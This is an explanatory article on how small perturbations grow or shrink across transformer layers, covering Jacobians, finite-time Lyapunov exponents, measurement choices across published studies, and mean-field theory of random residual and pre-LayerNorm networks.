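# How small perturbations grow and shrink across the layers of a transformer

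## What does it mean for a small change to grow or shrink across transformer layers?

Almost every large language model in use today is a transformer, a type of neural network. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), revises that vector in a stack of layers, and uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers.

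Suppose a researcher slightly alters one of these vectors at layer 5 and runs the remaining layers as usual. The vector that leaves layer 32 will differ from the one in the unaltered run. The difference may be much larger or much smaller than the original change, or it may be about the same size but point in a very different direction. The study of how such changes grow or shrink is called signal propagation. It began with networks whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were still random and has more recently turned to trained language models.

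### The residual stream and the block

Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each token position the residual stream. This total is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

The updates come from two kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions: each position receives a weighted average of information from itself and from earlier positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. One attention sub-layer followed by one MLP sub-layer makes a block. Most authors call a block a layer, and a "32-layer model" has 32 blocks. With x(l) for the residual stream that enters block l, and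 f_l for everything the block adds, the whole architecture comes down to one line:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

f_l also includes normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. LayerNorm shifts the entries to mean zero and scales them to unit variance; a common variant, RMSNorm, only scales. Transformer designs differ in where they normalise. The first transformers normalised the sum of the stream and the update, so every layer rescaled the stream itself. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes that design as superseded and lists pre-LayerNorm as a prevalent choice today. In pre-LayerNorm, each sub-layer receives a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalised original, as in Llama 3. Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 normalise the sub-layer's output before adding it to the stream.

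Pre-LayerNorm does not limit the length of the residual stream. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked the stream's variance in models they trained themselves. Before training, the variance rose about linearly with depth, and as training proceeded, the rise became roughly exponential. A change can therefore grow in length while shrinking relative to the stream. If a change goes from length 0.1 to 0.5 while the stream goes from length 10 to 100, the change has grown fivefold but halved as a share of the stream.

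Some recent models do not fit the one-line update. In its V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) replaced the single stream with several parallel ones and a small matrix that mixes them at every layer. The design restricts this matrix so that it can never lengthen a vector, but the restriction covers only what the layer carries over, not what it adds. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models.

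### From one layer to many

A perturbation δ is a change to the residual stream x at some layer, relative to an unchanged run on the same input. Block l adds an update f_l(x) to the stream, so after the block the two runs differ by δ plus the difference between their updates, f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x). For a small enough δ, the second term is very nearly Df_l δ, where Df_l is the matrix of derivatives of f_l at x. The new difference is therefore about (I + Df_l)δ, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix I + Df_l is the Jacobian of the block.

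Its two terms explain why residual networks change the length of a perturbation comparatively little. The identity passes δ on unchanged, and Df_l adds a response. The gain of the block is the length of the perturbation after the block divided by its length before. If the response is one tenth as long as δ, the gain is 1.1 when the response points the same way as δ and 0.9 when it points the opposite way. When the response is at right angles to δ, the gain is only about 1.005, because the two lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem, and 32 such blocks in a row lengthen the perturbation by about 17 percent. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so strong growth or decay requires responses that are large or that point along or against the perturbation.

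Normalisation affects how strongly a sub-layer responds to a perturbation. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) gives the Jacobian of RMSNorm, which removes the part of the perturbation that points along the stream vector and divides the rest by the vector's size. Doubling the length of the stream vector therefore halves a sub-layer's response to the same perturbation. The residual path still carries the removed part.

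By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers, called the cumulative Jacobian, is the product of the layers' Jacobians in order, each computed at the unperturbed run's input to that layer. In a two-dimensional example, each of two layers receives a vector (a, b). The first layer adds (0, a²/2) to its input, and the second adds (−b, 0). The initial vector is (1, 1), and the perturbation adds 0.1 to its first entry.

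| | Unchanged run | Perturbed run | Actual difference | Jacobian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (1.1, 1) | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1.5) | (1.1, 1.605) | (0.1, 0.105) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| After layer 2 | (−0.5, 1.5) | (−0.505, 1.605) | (−0.005, 0.105) | (0, 0.1) |

The first layer's Jacobian at this point has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second layer's has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Their product has rows (0, −1) and (1, 1). According to the Jacobian estimate, layer 1 lengthens the perturbation by a factor of 1.41 and layer 2 shortens it by the same factor, so the perturbation ends at its original length, rotated by a quarter turn. The estimate is slightly off because the first layer squares one of its inputs. If the perturbation is ten times as large, the final error is a hundred times as large, and the estimate is no longer much use.

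The gain depends on the starting direction. Applying a matrix to every perturbation of length 1 produces an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions), and the half-lengths of its axes are the matrix's singular values. The top singular value is the largest gain in any direction. Both layers in the example have singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62. Their product has the same singular values, so the pair's top gain is about 1.62, below the 2.62 that comes from multiplying the two layers' top gains. The perturbation that layer 1 stretches most comes out in a direction that layer 2 shrinks slightly, with a gain of 0.91. The top gain of a stack can never exceed the product of its layers' top gains, but it can fall far below it, so we can learn little about a whole model from measurements on single layers.

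### Depth as time

The update has the form of a rule for moving a system forward in time, since it adds a change to the present state to get the next one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) interprets it as Euler's method for solving a differential equation, with a step size of one. In this interpretation, tokens are particles, their vectors are positions, and attention is the force between them. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) also treats each block as one step of a dynamical system. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds that when layers are treated as time steps, position in the text acts as space, so a perturbation can spread to later tokens as it moves up through the layers.

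Treating a transformer's layers as time steps in a dynamical system is attractive because physicists and mathematicians have studied for more than a century how nearby trajectories separate. The comparison is limited, however, because each transformer block has its own weights, whereas a pendulum obeys the same law at every instant. Block 5 may stretch a perturbation along a direction that has no effect on what block 6 computes. Ideas that depend on repeating a single map, such as a fixed point that the system settles into, therefore no longer have a straightforward meaning.

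The other limitation is that a transformer has a finite number of steps, one per layer. Farid puts the number between 6 and about 100; Llama 3.1 8B has 32 and Google's Gemma 4 E4B has 42. The Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of separation, is the average growth rate as the number of steps goes to infinity. Ostrow and colleagues note that a transformer has no such limit, so they use only finite-time versions of the exponent.

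### Ordered, chaotic and marginal

If every layer of a 32-layer model multiplies the length of a perturbation by 0.9, the perturbation ends up at about 0.03 times its original length. With a gain of 1.1 per layer, it ends up about 21 times as long as it started, and with a gain of exactly 1, its length doesn't change. A network is ordered if perturbations shrink exponentially with depth, and chaotic if they grow exponentially. The marginal (or critical) case lies between these and includes both no change and growth or decay that follows a power of depth, such as its square root.

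These terms come from the theory of networks with random weights, where they describe how averages over many random draws of the weights change with depth. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) uses them in this sense. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, finds power-law growth, the marginal case, in untrained pre-LayerNorm transformers.

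"Chaotic" is a somewhat misleading word here. The same input and weights give the same result, so the computation is not random or erratic. The word also isn't used in its full textbook sense, which further requires motion that goes on indefinitely, stays within bounds and never repeats.

Applying the labels to an actual model is harder than defining them. Growth by the square root of depth gives a factor of 5.7 after 32 layers, and so does exponential growth of 5.6 percent per layer. Distinguishing the two requires measurements at intermediate layers. After 8 layers, the square-root law gives a factor of 2.8 and the exponential only 1.5. The gain also varies between layers in a real model. If the first 16 layers each multiply a perturbation by 1.2 and the last 16 each divide it by 1.2, the whole stack has a gain of 1, although the perturbation was about 18 times its original length halfway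 through.

### Three differences that are easy to confuse

So far, the only comparison has been between a run and its perturbed copy, with the same prompt and at the same position and depth. The literature also contains two other comparisons, often described in the same terms.

The difference between two tokens within a single run can also change across layers, without any perturbation. The vectors for "cat" and "sat" may become more alike as they pass through the layers. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, all the tokens of a sequence end up pointing in one direction. This can happen while perturbations keep their length. For example, if a layer adds (10, 10) to two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the angle between them drops from 90 degrees to about 5. But the layer's Jacobian is the identity, so every perturbation passes through unchanged.

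The last comparison is between two generated texts. A language model generates a token, appends it to the input and runs through all its layers again, so a small change at the start can also grow from token to token. Jaca and colleagues call the progression across tokens the horizontal direction and the passage through the layers the vertical one. They made tiny random changes to the vectors of a prompt in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and always used the most probable token. In roughly 90 percent of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes even shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts diverged quickly after that.

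Choosing a token is a discontinuous step, so when the two best candidates are almost tied, a tiny change can swap them. This can happen even in a model whose layers shrink every perturbation they receive, so a different token does not show that the stack of layers is chaotic.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability research studies what a model's internal vectors represent and how they lead to its output. Many of its methods assume that a small change at one layer has a predictable, proportional effect many layers later. A recent example is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compute the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the last one and average it over positions and a thousand prompts. They use the resulting matrix in place of the layers in between to identify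 which words an internal vector inclines the model to produce.

Ostrow and colleagues caution that a Jacobian is accurate only near the point where it is computed, and that an average of many Jacobians may not resemble any of them. The error in a linear approximation of an early layer is itself a perturbation, which later layers can grow or shrink. If each layer multiplies the error by 0.9, about 3% of it remains after 32 more layers, whereas a factor of 1.1 makes it 21 times as large.

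## How is the growth measured, and why do the measures disagree?

A layer that multiplies the first coordinate of a two-dimensional perturbation by 4 and halves the second has a largest gain of 4, a gain of 1/2 along the second axis, and a root-mean-square gain of about 2.85 over all directions. All three numbers are correct, and published studies of transformers use all three kinds. The studies disagree partly because their models differ and partly because they report different kinds of gain.

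### From endless time to a finite stack

The oldest measure belongs to systems that run forever. If a tiny initial difference δ(0) becomes δ(t) after t steps, the largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ = lim (t → ∞) (1/t) log( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| )

where log is the natural logarithm. A value of 0.1 means growth of about 10.5 percent per step, and a negative value means that the trajectories converge. Almost every starting direction gives the same answer, because the fastest-growing part of the difference eventually outweighs the rest. The starting point drops out as well: Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, cite the multiplicative ergodic theorem, by which the rate approaches the same limit for every input.

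The finite-time version, for a stack of L layers with cumulative Jacobian J, is

Λ = (1/L) log σ_max(J)

where σ_max is the top singular value. It answers a narrower question: how fast, on average, can any tiny perturbation of this particular input grow over these particular layers? At a rate of 0.1 per layer, a perturbation needs 69 layers to grow a thousandfold, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B has.

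In trained networks, the exponents depend on the input. Storm and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to classify inputs. The exponents were large for inputs near the boundary between two classes, and small or negative for images of digits well inside a class. The average over inputs can be zero while some inputs have large positive exponents, so a single figure for a language model means little without the spread across prompts.

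Storm and colleagues found that, near the class boundary in their toy problem, the total log gain levelled off as they made the networks deeper. When this happens, dividing by L makes the exponent fall with depth even though the output stays just as sensitive. For example, a total gain of 10 gives an exponent of 0.19 in a 12-layer model and 0.07 in a 32-layer one.

### Finding the top gain without the matrix

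For a single token in Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million entries. It fits easily in memory, and Fernando and Guitchounts computed such matrices in full. But if the perturbation can affect every position of a 1,000-token prompt, the matrix has about 17 trillion entries and takes up 67 terabytes.

Power iteration finds the top singular value without storing the matrix. It needs two operations, both of which standard machine-learning software provides. A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, carries a direction v forward through the layers alongside the ordinary computation. A vector-Jacobian product, Jᵀu, carries a vector u backward from output to input, as training does when it computes gradients. Each costs only a small multiple of one run of the model. The procedure is:

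1. Choose a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Jv. The length of u is the current estimate of the top gain.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu.
4. Divide w by its length, take the result as the new v, and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies v by JᵀJ, which stretches each singular direction by the square of its gain, so the direction with the largest gain makes up a growing share of v. The first layer in the previous section's two-layer example has a Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Starting from v = (1, 0), the first three estimates of the largest gain are 1.414, 1.612 and 1.618. The third matches the exact value to three decimals.

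*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proposes this procedure for penalising a network's top gain during training, and notes that software with only backward products can use them to construct forward products. Farid used ten rounds per estimate for the layers of small language models. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) also uses ten rounds for a model that applies the same computation repeatedly, and 98.6 percent of its estimates passed a test of whether the value had stopped changing.

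Ten rounds are plenty when the largest singular value is well above the next. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two largest singular values of Llama 3.1 8B for the prompt "The capital of France is" are 615.3 and 386.9. Each round multiplies the second direction's share relative to the first by 0.40, so about a ten-thousandth of it is left after ten rounds.

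The method does much worse on a flat spectrum. If a layer has a gain of 1 in one direction and 0.9 in the other 4,095, a random start has only about 1/64 of its length along the top direction, and the estimate after ten rounds is 0.902. This estimate is 10 percent too low, but it would pass a test that allows changes of up to 0.1 percent, because it changes by less than that between the ninth and tenth rounds. The estimate can never be too high, since the layer can't stretch any vector by more than the top gain. The error in a single layer's log gain is 0.10, as large as the growth rates that researchers try to distinguish in many of these studies. Farid found the same kind of underestimate when calculating the curvature of the training loss, where several of the largest eigenvalues lay close together.

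### The largest gain and the average gain

Theories of random networks mostly work with an average. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, introduced the averaged partial Jacobian norm. For a transformer with n tokens and d entries per token, Alekseev writes it as

𝒥 = (1/nd) E[ ‖J‖² ]

Here ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, and E is the average over random draws of the weights. Dividing by nd turns the sum into a mean, so 𝒥 is the mean squared gain of a perturbation in a random direction. It describes a typical perturbation in a typical network with weights drawn from a given distribution. Doshi and colleagues estimate 𝒥 with little computation, using only products of J with random vectors and averaging their squared lengths.

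Because 𝒥 is squared, 21 percent growth per layer in 𝒥 corresponds to 10 percent growth in length. A trained model has only one set of weights, so researchers who apply the measure to it must average over inputs instead of weights.

In thousands of dimensions, the top gain and the average gain can differ greatly. Suppose a stack stretches one of 4,096 directions by a factor of 64 and leaves the others alone. The top gain is 64, but the mean squared gain is (64² + 4,095)/4,096, or almost exactly 2, which makes the root-mean-square gain 1.41. The average is this low because a random perturbation has very little of its length along the stretched direction, and even after stretching, that part is only about as long as the rest. Spread over 32 layers, the top gain corresponds to a rate of 0.13 per layer, which suggests strong exponential growth, while the average gain corresponds to 0.011, which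 suggests almost none.

The ratio of top gain to root-mean-square gain always lies between 1 and the square root of the number of dimensions, so its maximum for Llama 3.1 8B is 64. The model's ratio is well towards that maximum. Fernando and Guitchounts report an effective rank of 6.7 for its full stack, meaning that about seven directions carry most of the squared gain. The top direction must then hold at least 1/6.7 of the total squared gain, which makes the top gain at least 25 times the root-mean-square gain. With so few directions involved, the gain measured from a single random perturbation is also unreliable. If one direction carried all the gain, half of all random perturbations would have less than 0.67 times the root-mean-square gain.

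The order of averaging also matters. If the gain is 10 for one prompt and 0.1 for another, the average log gain is zero, which suggests no growth, but the root-mean-square gain is 7.1 because squaring gives large values most of the weight. Studies that average exponents can therefore disagree with studies that average squared gains about whether perturbations grow at all.

### One direction, or two actual runs

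Interpretability researchers often care about one particular perturbation, such as a vector they believe represents a concept. For a direction v of length 1, the gain is |Jv|, which can be computed with a single Jacobian-vector product. Islam and colleagues call this gain the absolute directional condition number and prefer it to the top gain, which they consider too pessimistic for high-dimensional networks.

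The result depends on how much of v lies along each singular direction. If c_i is the component of v along the i-th direction and σ_i is that direction's gain, then |Jv|² is the sum of all the c_i²σ_i². For the prompt about France, the smallest singular value is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so a perturbation in that direction almost disappears. But a vector whose component along the top direction is only 1 percent of its length has a gain of at least 6. The gain of one concept vector therefore does not predict the gain of a similar one.

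The most direct measure uses no derivatives at all. It runs the model twice, once on x and once on x + εv, and divides the difference between the outputs by the size of the change:

D(ε, v) = |f(x + εv) − f(x)| / ε

D is the gain of an actual perturbation of size ε, including the effects that a linear approximation leaves out. In exact arithmetic, D approaches |Jv| as ε shrinks, but on a real computer rounding errors dominate once ε is very small. A value of D is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also states ε.

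Some studies compare the two runs by angle instead of distance. Jaca and colleagues mainly use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For small angles, this is about half the square of the angle. If the angle grows by 10 percent per step, the cosine distance grows by 21 percent, so an exponent fitted to the cosine distance is twice the one fitted to the angle.

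### Allowing for the growth of the stream

Since each sub-layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, what counts for later computation is the size of a perturbation relative to the stream. Farid therefore defines a relative exponent for each layer l:

Λ̃_l = log σ_l − log( |x(l+1)| / |x(l)| )

Here σ_l is the top gain of the layer, and the second term is the log growth of the stream. A value of zero means the fastest-growing perturbation grows only as fast as the stream.

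The correction can change the sign of the result. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) measured the growth of the stream in three models on Wikipedia text. The last column below gives the relative exponent that a layer with a top gain of 1.2 would have in each model.

| Model | Stream growth per layer | Relative exponent at gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.111 | +0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.077 | +0.11 |
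| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.326 | −0.10 |

The same gain thus counts as growth in the first two models and as decay in the third.

However, a single growth rate cannot hold for a whole model. At 1.326 per layer, the stream of Qwen3-8B-Base would become more than 25,000 times as long over its 36 layers, but Dhor and Chen found a factor of only 4.4 over the range of layers they analysed. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the stream's growth in an older 40-layer Qwen model dropped clearly after the tenth layer, from a factor of about 1.32 per layer to 1.08. Farid's formula accounts for such changes because it uses each layer's own ratio.

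The correction works less well when tokens differ from one another. Li and colleagues also saw that the vectors of a few tokens, including the first two, jumped in length at particular layers while most grew smoothly. Farid measures the length of all 16 token vectors taken together. If one of them is 100 times as long as each of the others, it contributes more than 99 percent of the total squared length, and the correction mostly reflects that token.

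The per-layer corrections for a whole stack add up to the log of the ratio of the last stream length to the first. Farid does not subtract this term from the whole-stack exponent, so the study's per-layer and whole-stack figures are on different scales and cannot be compared directly.

### Why the gains of single layers do not multiply

The top gain of a stack equals the product of its layers' top gains only if every layer passes on exactly the direction that the next one stretches most. Farid measures how nearly this holds with a ratio, here called the alignment ratio:

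κ = log σ_max(whole stack) / (log σ_1 + log σ_2 + … + log σ_L)

The layer from the start of this section has the matrix diag(4, 1/2). Two such layers in a row give diag(16, 1/4). The top gain is 16, the product of 4 and 4, so κ is 1. If the second layer is diag(1/2, 4) instead, it stretches just as strongly but along the other axis. The pair then has the matrix diag(2, 2), so its top gain is only 2 and κ is log 2 / log 16, or 0.25.

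The average gain also depends on alignment. One such layer has a mean squared gain of 8.125, while the mean squared gain of two layers is 128 for the aligned pair and 4 for the crossed pair. If a random rotation came between the two layers, the expected value would be 8.125 squared, or 66. Random weights scramble directions similarly, and Doshi and colleagues show that in very wide random networks, the mean squared gain of a stack is the product of one factor per layer. Training can align the layers or set them against each other, so multiplying per-layer factors may give the wrong result in a trained model.

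The alignment ratio κ also depends on the overall size of the gains, not only on how well the layers' preferred directions match. Doubling every gain in the crossed pair gives diag(8, 1) and diag(1, 8). The preferred directions are just as badly matched as before, but the pair's top gain is now 8 and κ rises to 0.5. A change in κ during training may therefore come from a change in alignment or in the overall size of the gains. The ratio can turn negative when the stack shrinks every perturbation, and it becomes erratic when the layers' log gains add up to nearly zero.

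Fernando and Guitchounts use a measure that overall scaling does not affect. They compute the overlap between the 64 output directions into which one layer stretches most and the 64 input directions that the next layer stretches most. The overlap is 1 for identical sets and about 0.016 for unrelated ones in 4,096 dimensions. Neighbouring layers in their models scored close to the value for unrelated sets, which fits the ratios well below 1 that Farid found in two small trained models.

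### What a study has to report

Even studies that use the same formula may apply it to different objects. Because of the choices below, most published figures cannot be compared directly.

| Study | Where the perturbation acts | Direction | Treatment of stream length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | All positions of a 16-token text | The most stretched | Corrected for single layers only |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | One token with no others present | All, from the full matrix | No correction |
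| Alekseev | All positions | Average over directions | No correction |
| Islam and colleagues | Input embedding | Singular, coordinate and random directions | Output taken after the final normalisation |
| Jaca and colleagues | All positions of the prompt | Random, with fixed total length | Cosine distance ignores length |

The number of token positions affects the measured growth most. In a model whose tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, the Jacobian for a short text is a block within the Jacobian for any longer text that begins the same way. The top gain over all positions therefore cannot fall as the text continues. A gain measured over the first 16 tokens is a lower bound on the gain over 1,000 tokens of the same text, but it doesn't show how much larger that gain is.

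At the other extreme, Fernando and Guitchounts computed the exact Jacobian of each block for a lone token, using activations from real text as input. A lone token attends only to itself, whatever its vector contains, so a perturbation cannot change the attention weights or spread to other positions. These Jacobians therefore include the MLP and the direct path through attention, but omit any growth that comes from tokens acting on one another.

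A study should also state what it counts as a layer and where it stops measuring. Alekseev counts attention and the MLP as separate layers, so 10 percent growth per layer compounds to 21 percent per block. Farid stops before the final normalisation. Islam and colleagues measure the vector that the model multiplies by its output matrix. In Llama, this vector comes after the final normalisation, so their gains already include a division by the length of the final residual stream vector.

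Numerical precision matters most when growth is measured by comparing actual runs of the model. Farid computed Jacobians with 32-bit numbers, as did Fernando and Guitchounts, and these numbers carry about seven significant digits. Language models often run in a 16-bit format that carries only two or three. At that precision, a change of one part in a thousand to an entry of the residual stream can be rounded away before the first layer acts on it.

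## What does theory predict for a transformer with random weights?

Before training, a network's weights are random, so its average behaviour can be calculated. Each entry of a wide layer's output is a sum of thousands of independent random terms, so the mean squared gain barely changes from one draw of the weights to the next. In much simpler networks, perturbations usually grow or shrink exponentially with depth. The calculation for a transformer with pre-LayerNorm builds on work with those networks and gives growth by a power of depth, which is the marginal case between exponential growth and exponential shrinkage.

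### Plain networks and the edge of chaos

In a fully connected network without residual connections, each layer applies an activation function φ, such as tanh, to every entry of its input, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and adds a constant (a bias) to each entry. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) calculated how vectors change as they pass through such a network. They drew the weights and biases from normal distributions with variances σ_w²/N and σ_b², where N is the number of entries per layer.

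Let q(l) be the mean squared entry of the vector at layer l. When N is large,

q(l+1) = σ_w² E[ φ(√q(l) · z)² ] + σ_b²

where z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. With tanh, q often settles at a fixed value q* within about four layers.

Now take two inputs whose vectors have both reached this length, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always leads to c = 1. If the two vectors differ slightly, each layer multiplies the small quantity 1 − c by

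χ = σ_w² E[ φ′(√q* · z)² ]

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. For vectors of equal length, 1 − c is proportional to the squared distance between them, so χ is also the mean squared gain of a small random perturbation over one layer. The perturbation's length therefore grows at a rate of (1/2) log χ per layer. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, note that this rate equals the largest Lyapunov exponent when the network is infinitely wide. The top gain of a single layer is higher. For a square matrix of independent normal entries, it is twice the root-mean-square gain. But because random weights scramble directions between layers, this advantage adds almost nothing to the long-run rate.

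If χ is below 1, the network is ordered, and all inputs end up at the same point. If χ is above 1, it is chaotic, and nearby inputs separate until the cosine between them reaches a fixed value below 1. Researchers call the boundary, χ = 1, the edge of chaos. For tanh with σ_b = 0.3, Tamai and colleagues place it at σ_w ≈ 1.396.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) connected χ to training. A network can train only if differences between inputs reach the last layer and gradients reach the first. Gradients pass through the same Jacobians, transposed, so their mean squared size also changes by a factor of χ per layer. In random networks with 240 layers, the measured gradients vanished or exploded exponentially over many orders of magnitude, much as the formula predicts.

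In the ordered phase, 1 − c falls by a factor of e every ξ = −1/log χ layers. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on small images and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ. That limit is about 57 layers when χ is 0.9 and about 600 when χ is 0.99, and there is no limit when χ is 1.

They also found that stable gradients are not enough to make a very deep network trainable. Dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, can leave the size of the gradients stable near the edge of chaos. But two copies of the same input drift apart because different neurons are switched off for each. Switching off 1 percent of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and the depth scale for correlations predicted this limit well.

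Even at the edge of chaos, a plain tanh network does not preserve differences perfectly. Tamai and colleagues show that 1 − c decays there in proportion to 1/l, a power law and so a marginal case in the sense used here. Reaching the edge also takes careful tuning. In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) reach it by using tanh for some neurons and a smooth function called Swish for others. Test performance on two image datasets was best near the mixture their theory predicts for the edge.

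### What residual connections change

In a residual layer with random weights, the residual branch's response to a perturbation is on average at right angles to the perturbation, so their squared lengths add and the mean squared gain is always above 1. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) found that how much the gain exceeds 1 depends on the activation function.

With tanh, each layer adds a vector of roughly constant size, so q grows in proportion to depth. As q grows, more tanh inputs lie far from zero, where the slope is almost zero. Deeper layers therefore respond less to a perturbation, and the total squared gain grows like exp(√l), which is slower than exponential in l but faster than any power of l.

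ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not limit growth in this way, because its slope is 1 for half of all inputs, however large they are. The weight variances in one simulation by Yang and Schoenholz give a squared gain of about 2.27 per layer. Numbers that grow at this rate exceed the 32-bit range after 108 layers, and the simulated networks overflowed after around 100.

This ReLU network is chaotic by the definition in the first section. But apart from the small effect of the biases, its stream grows by the same factor of 2.27 as the perturbation, so the perturbation doesn't grow relative to the stream. The training results suggest that relative growth matters more than absolute growth. Among ReLU residual networks, Yang and Schoenholz got the best accuracy from the starting weights with the strongest growth that the computer could still represent.

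Doshi and colleagues then added LayerNorm. In their network, each layer multiplies the stream by a number μ and adds an update computed from a normalised copy. Let B be the mean squared entry of the update, and let A/q be the mean squared response to a perturbation of length 1. When μ is below 1, the stream settles where shrinkage and updates balance, at q = B/(1 − μ²), and the squared gain per layer settles at

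μ² + (1 − μ²)A/B

With A/B = 0.5, this is 0.5 for μ = 0, 0.905 for μ = 0.9, and exactly 1 for μ = 1. Setting μ = 1 gives the ordinary residual connection, and the result is then 1 for any weight variance. In this case the stream keeps growing, so LayerNorm divides the perturbation by a larger number at each layer, and each layer responds less than the one before.

### Deriving the growth under pre-LayerNorm

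A gain that approaches 1 per layer can still accumulate over many layers, and Alekseev calculates how much for transformers. Consider a stack of MLP sub-layers first. Each normalises the stream, multiplies it by a random matrix, applies ReLU and multiplies by another random matrix. If σ² is the product of the two weight variances, suitably scaled, then the update has a mean squared entry of s = σ²/2, because ReLU discards half of the signal. The update is uncorrelated with the stream, so

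q(l+1) = q(l) + s

A perturbation δ meets the same matrices and the same ReLU, but LayerNorm has first divided it by √q(l). The mean squared length of the response is therefore s/q(l) times that of δ. The response is also uncorrelated with δ, so the layer multiplies the mean squared gain by

1 + s/q(l) = (q(l) + s)/q(l) = q(l+1)/q(l)

In the product over all layers, every intermediate q cancels. The mean squared gain after l layers is exactly

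𝒥(l) = q(l)/q(0) = 1 + l·s/q(0)

The average squared lengths of the perturbation and the stream both grow linearly with depth, and their ratio stays the same from layer to layer.

The table gives the mean squared gain for s = 0.5 and q(0) = 1. The third column keeps the same weights but replaces LayerNorm with the error function, which is similar to tanh. Its figures come from Alekseev's layer-by-layer formulas. The last column shows the gain that a constant factor per layer would produce.

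| Layers | LayerNorm | Error function instead | Constant factor of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 17 | about 75 | 21 |
| 128 | 65 | about 18,000 | about 200,000 |
| 320 | 161 | about 9 million | about 2 × 10¹³ |

At 32 layers, the power law gives a growth rate of length of 0.044 per layer, and the exponential gives 0.048. At 320 layers, the exponential's rate is still 0.048, but the power law's has dropped to 0.008. A positive rate in a single model of ordinary depth is therefore not evidence of chaos, since a random pre-LayerNorm network also has one.

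The cancellation is exact for ReLU because A and B are equal. For other activation functions, the same argument gives a squared gain that grows as l to the power A/B. For GELU, a smoothed ReLU that many transformers use, A/B is about 1.07 when the inputs have unit variance. The perturbation then grows slightly faster than the stream, and a tenfold increase in depth raises its length relative to the stream's by about 9 percent.

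### Adding attention

Attention lengthens the stream without amplifying most perturbations. With random weights, the attention scores are small, so each position receives nearly the average of all n tokens. Random attention also makes the tokens' vectors point in increasingly similar directions with depth. When they do, their average is about as long as each vector, and attention adds a = σ_OV² to the stream's mean squared entry, where σ_OV² is the product of the two weight variances in the attention sub-layer. Perturbations that differ randomly from token to token mostly cancel in the average, so their direct contribution is smaller by a factor of n.

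Each block thus adds s + a to q, while the squared gain is still only 1 + s/q. After k blocks, q is about k(s + a), and the gain of the next block is about 1 + ζ/k with

ζ = s/(s + a)

The logarithm of the total squared gain is the sum of ζ/k over the blocks, which is about ζ log b after b blocks, so the squared gain grows as b^ζ. This is Alekseev's exponent, ζ = (σ²/2) / (σ²/2 + σ_OV²), which always lies between 0 and 1.

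Alekseev's vision transformer starts training with σ ≈ 0.61 and σ_OV ≈ 0.31, which gives ζ ≈ 0.66. If such a network were ten times as deep, a perturbation's length would grow by a further factor of about 2.1 and the stream's length by 3.2, so the perturbation would shrink by about a third relative to the stream. Within the same network, a perturbation's growth between two blocks depends only on the ratio of their depths. It becomes about 1.3 times as long between blocks 16 and 32, and about twice as long between blocks 4 and 32.

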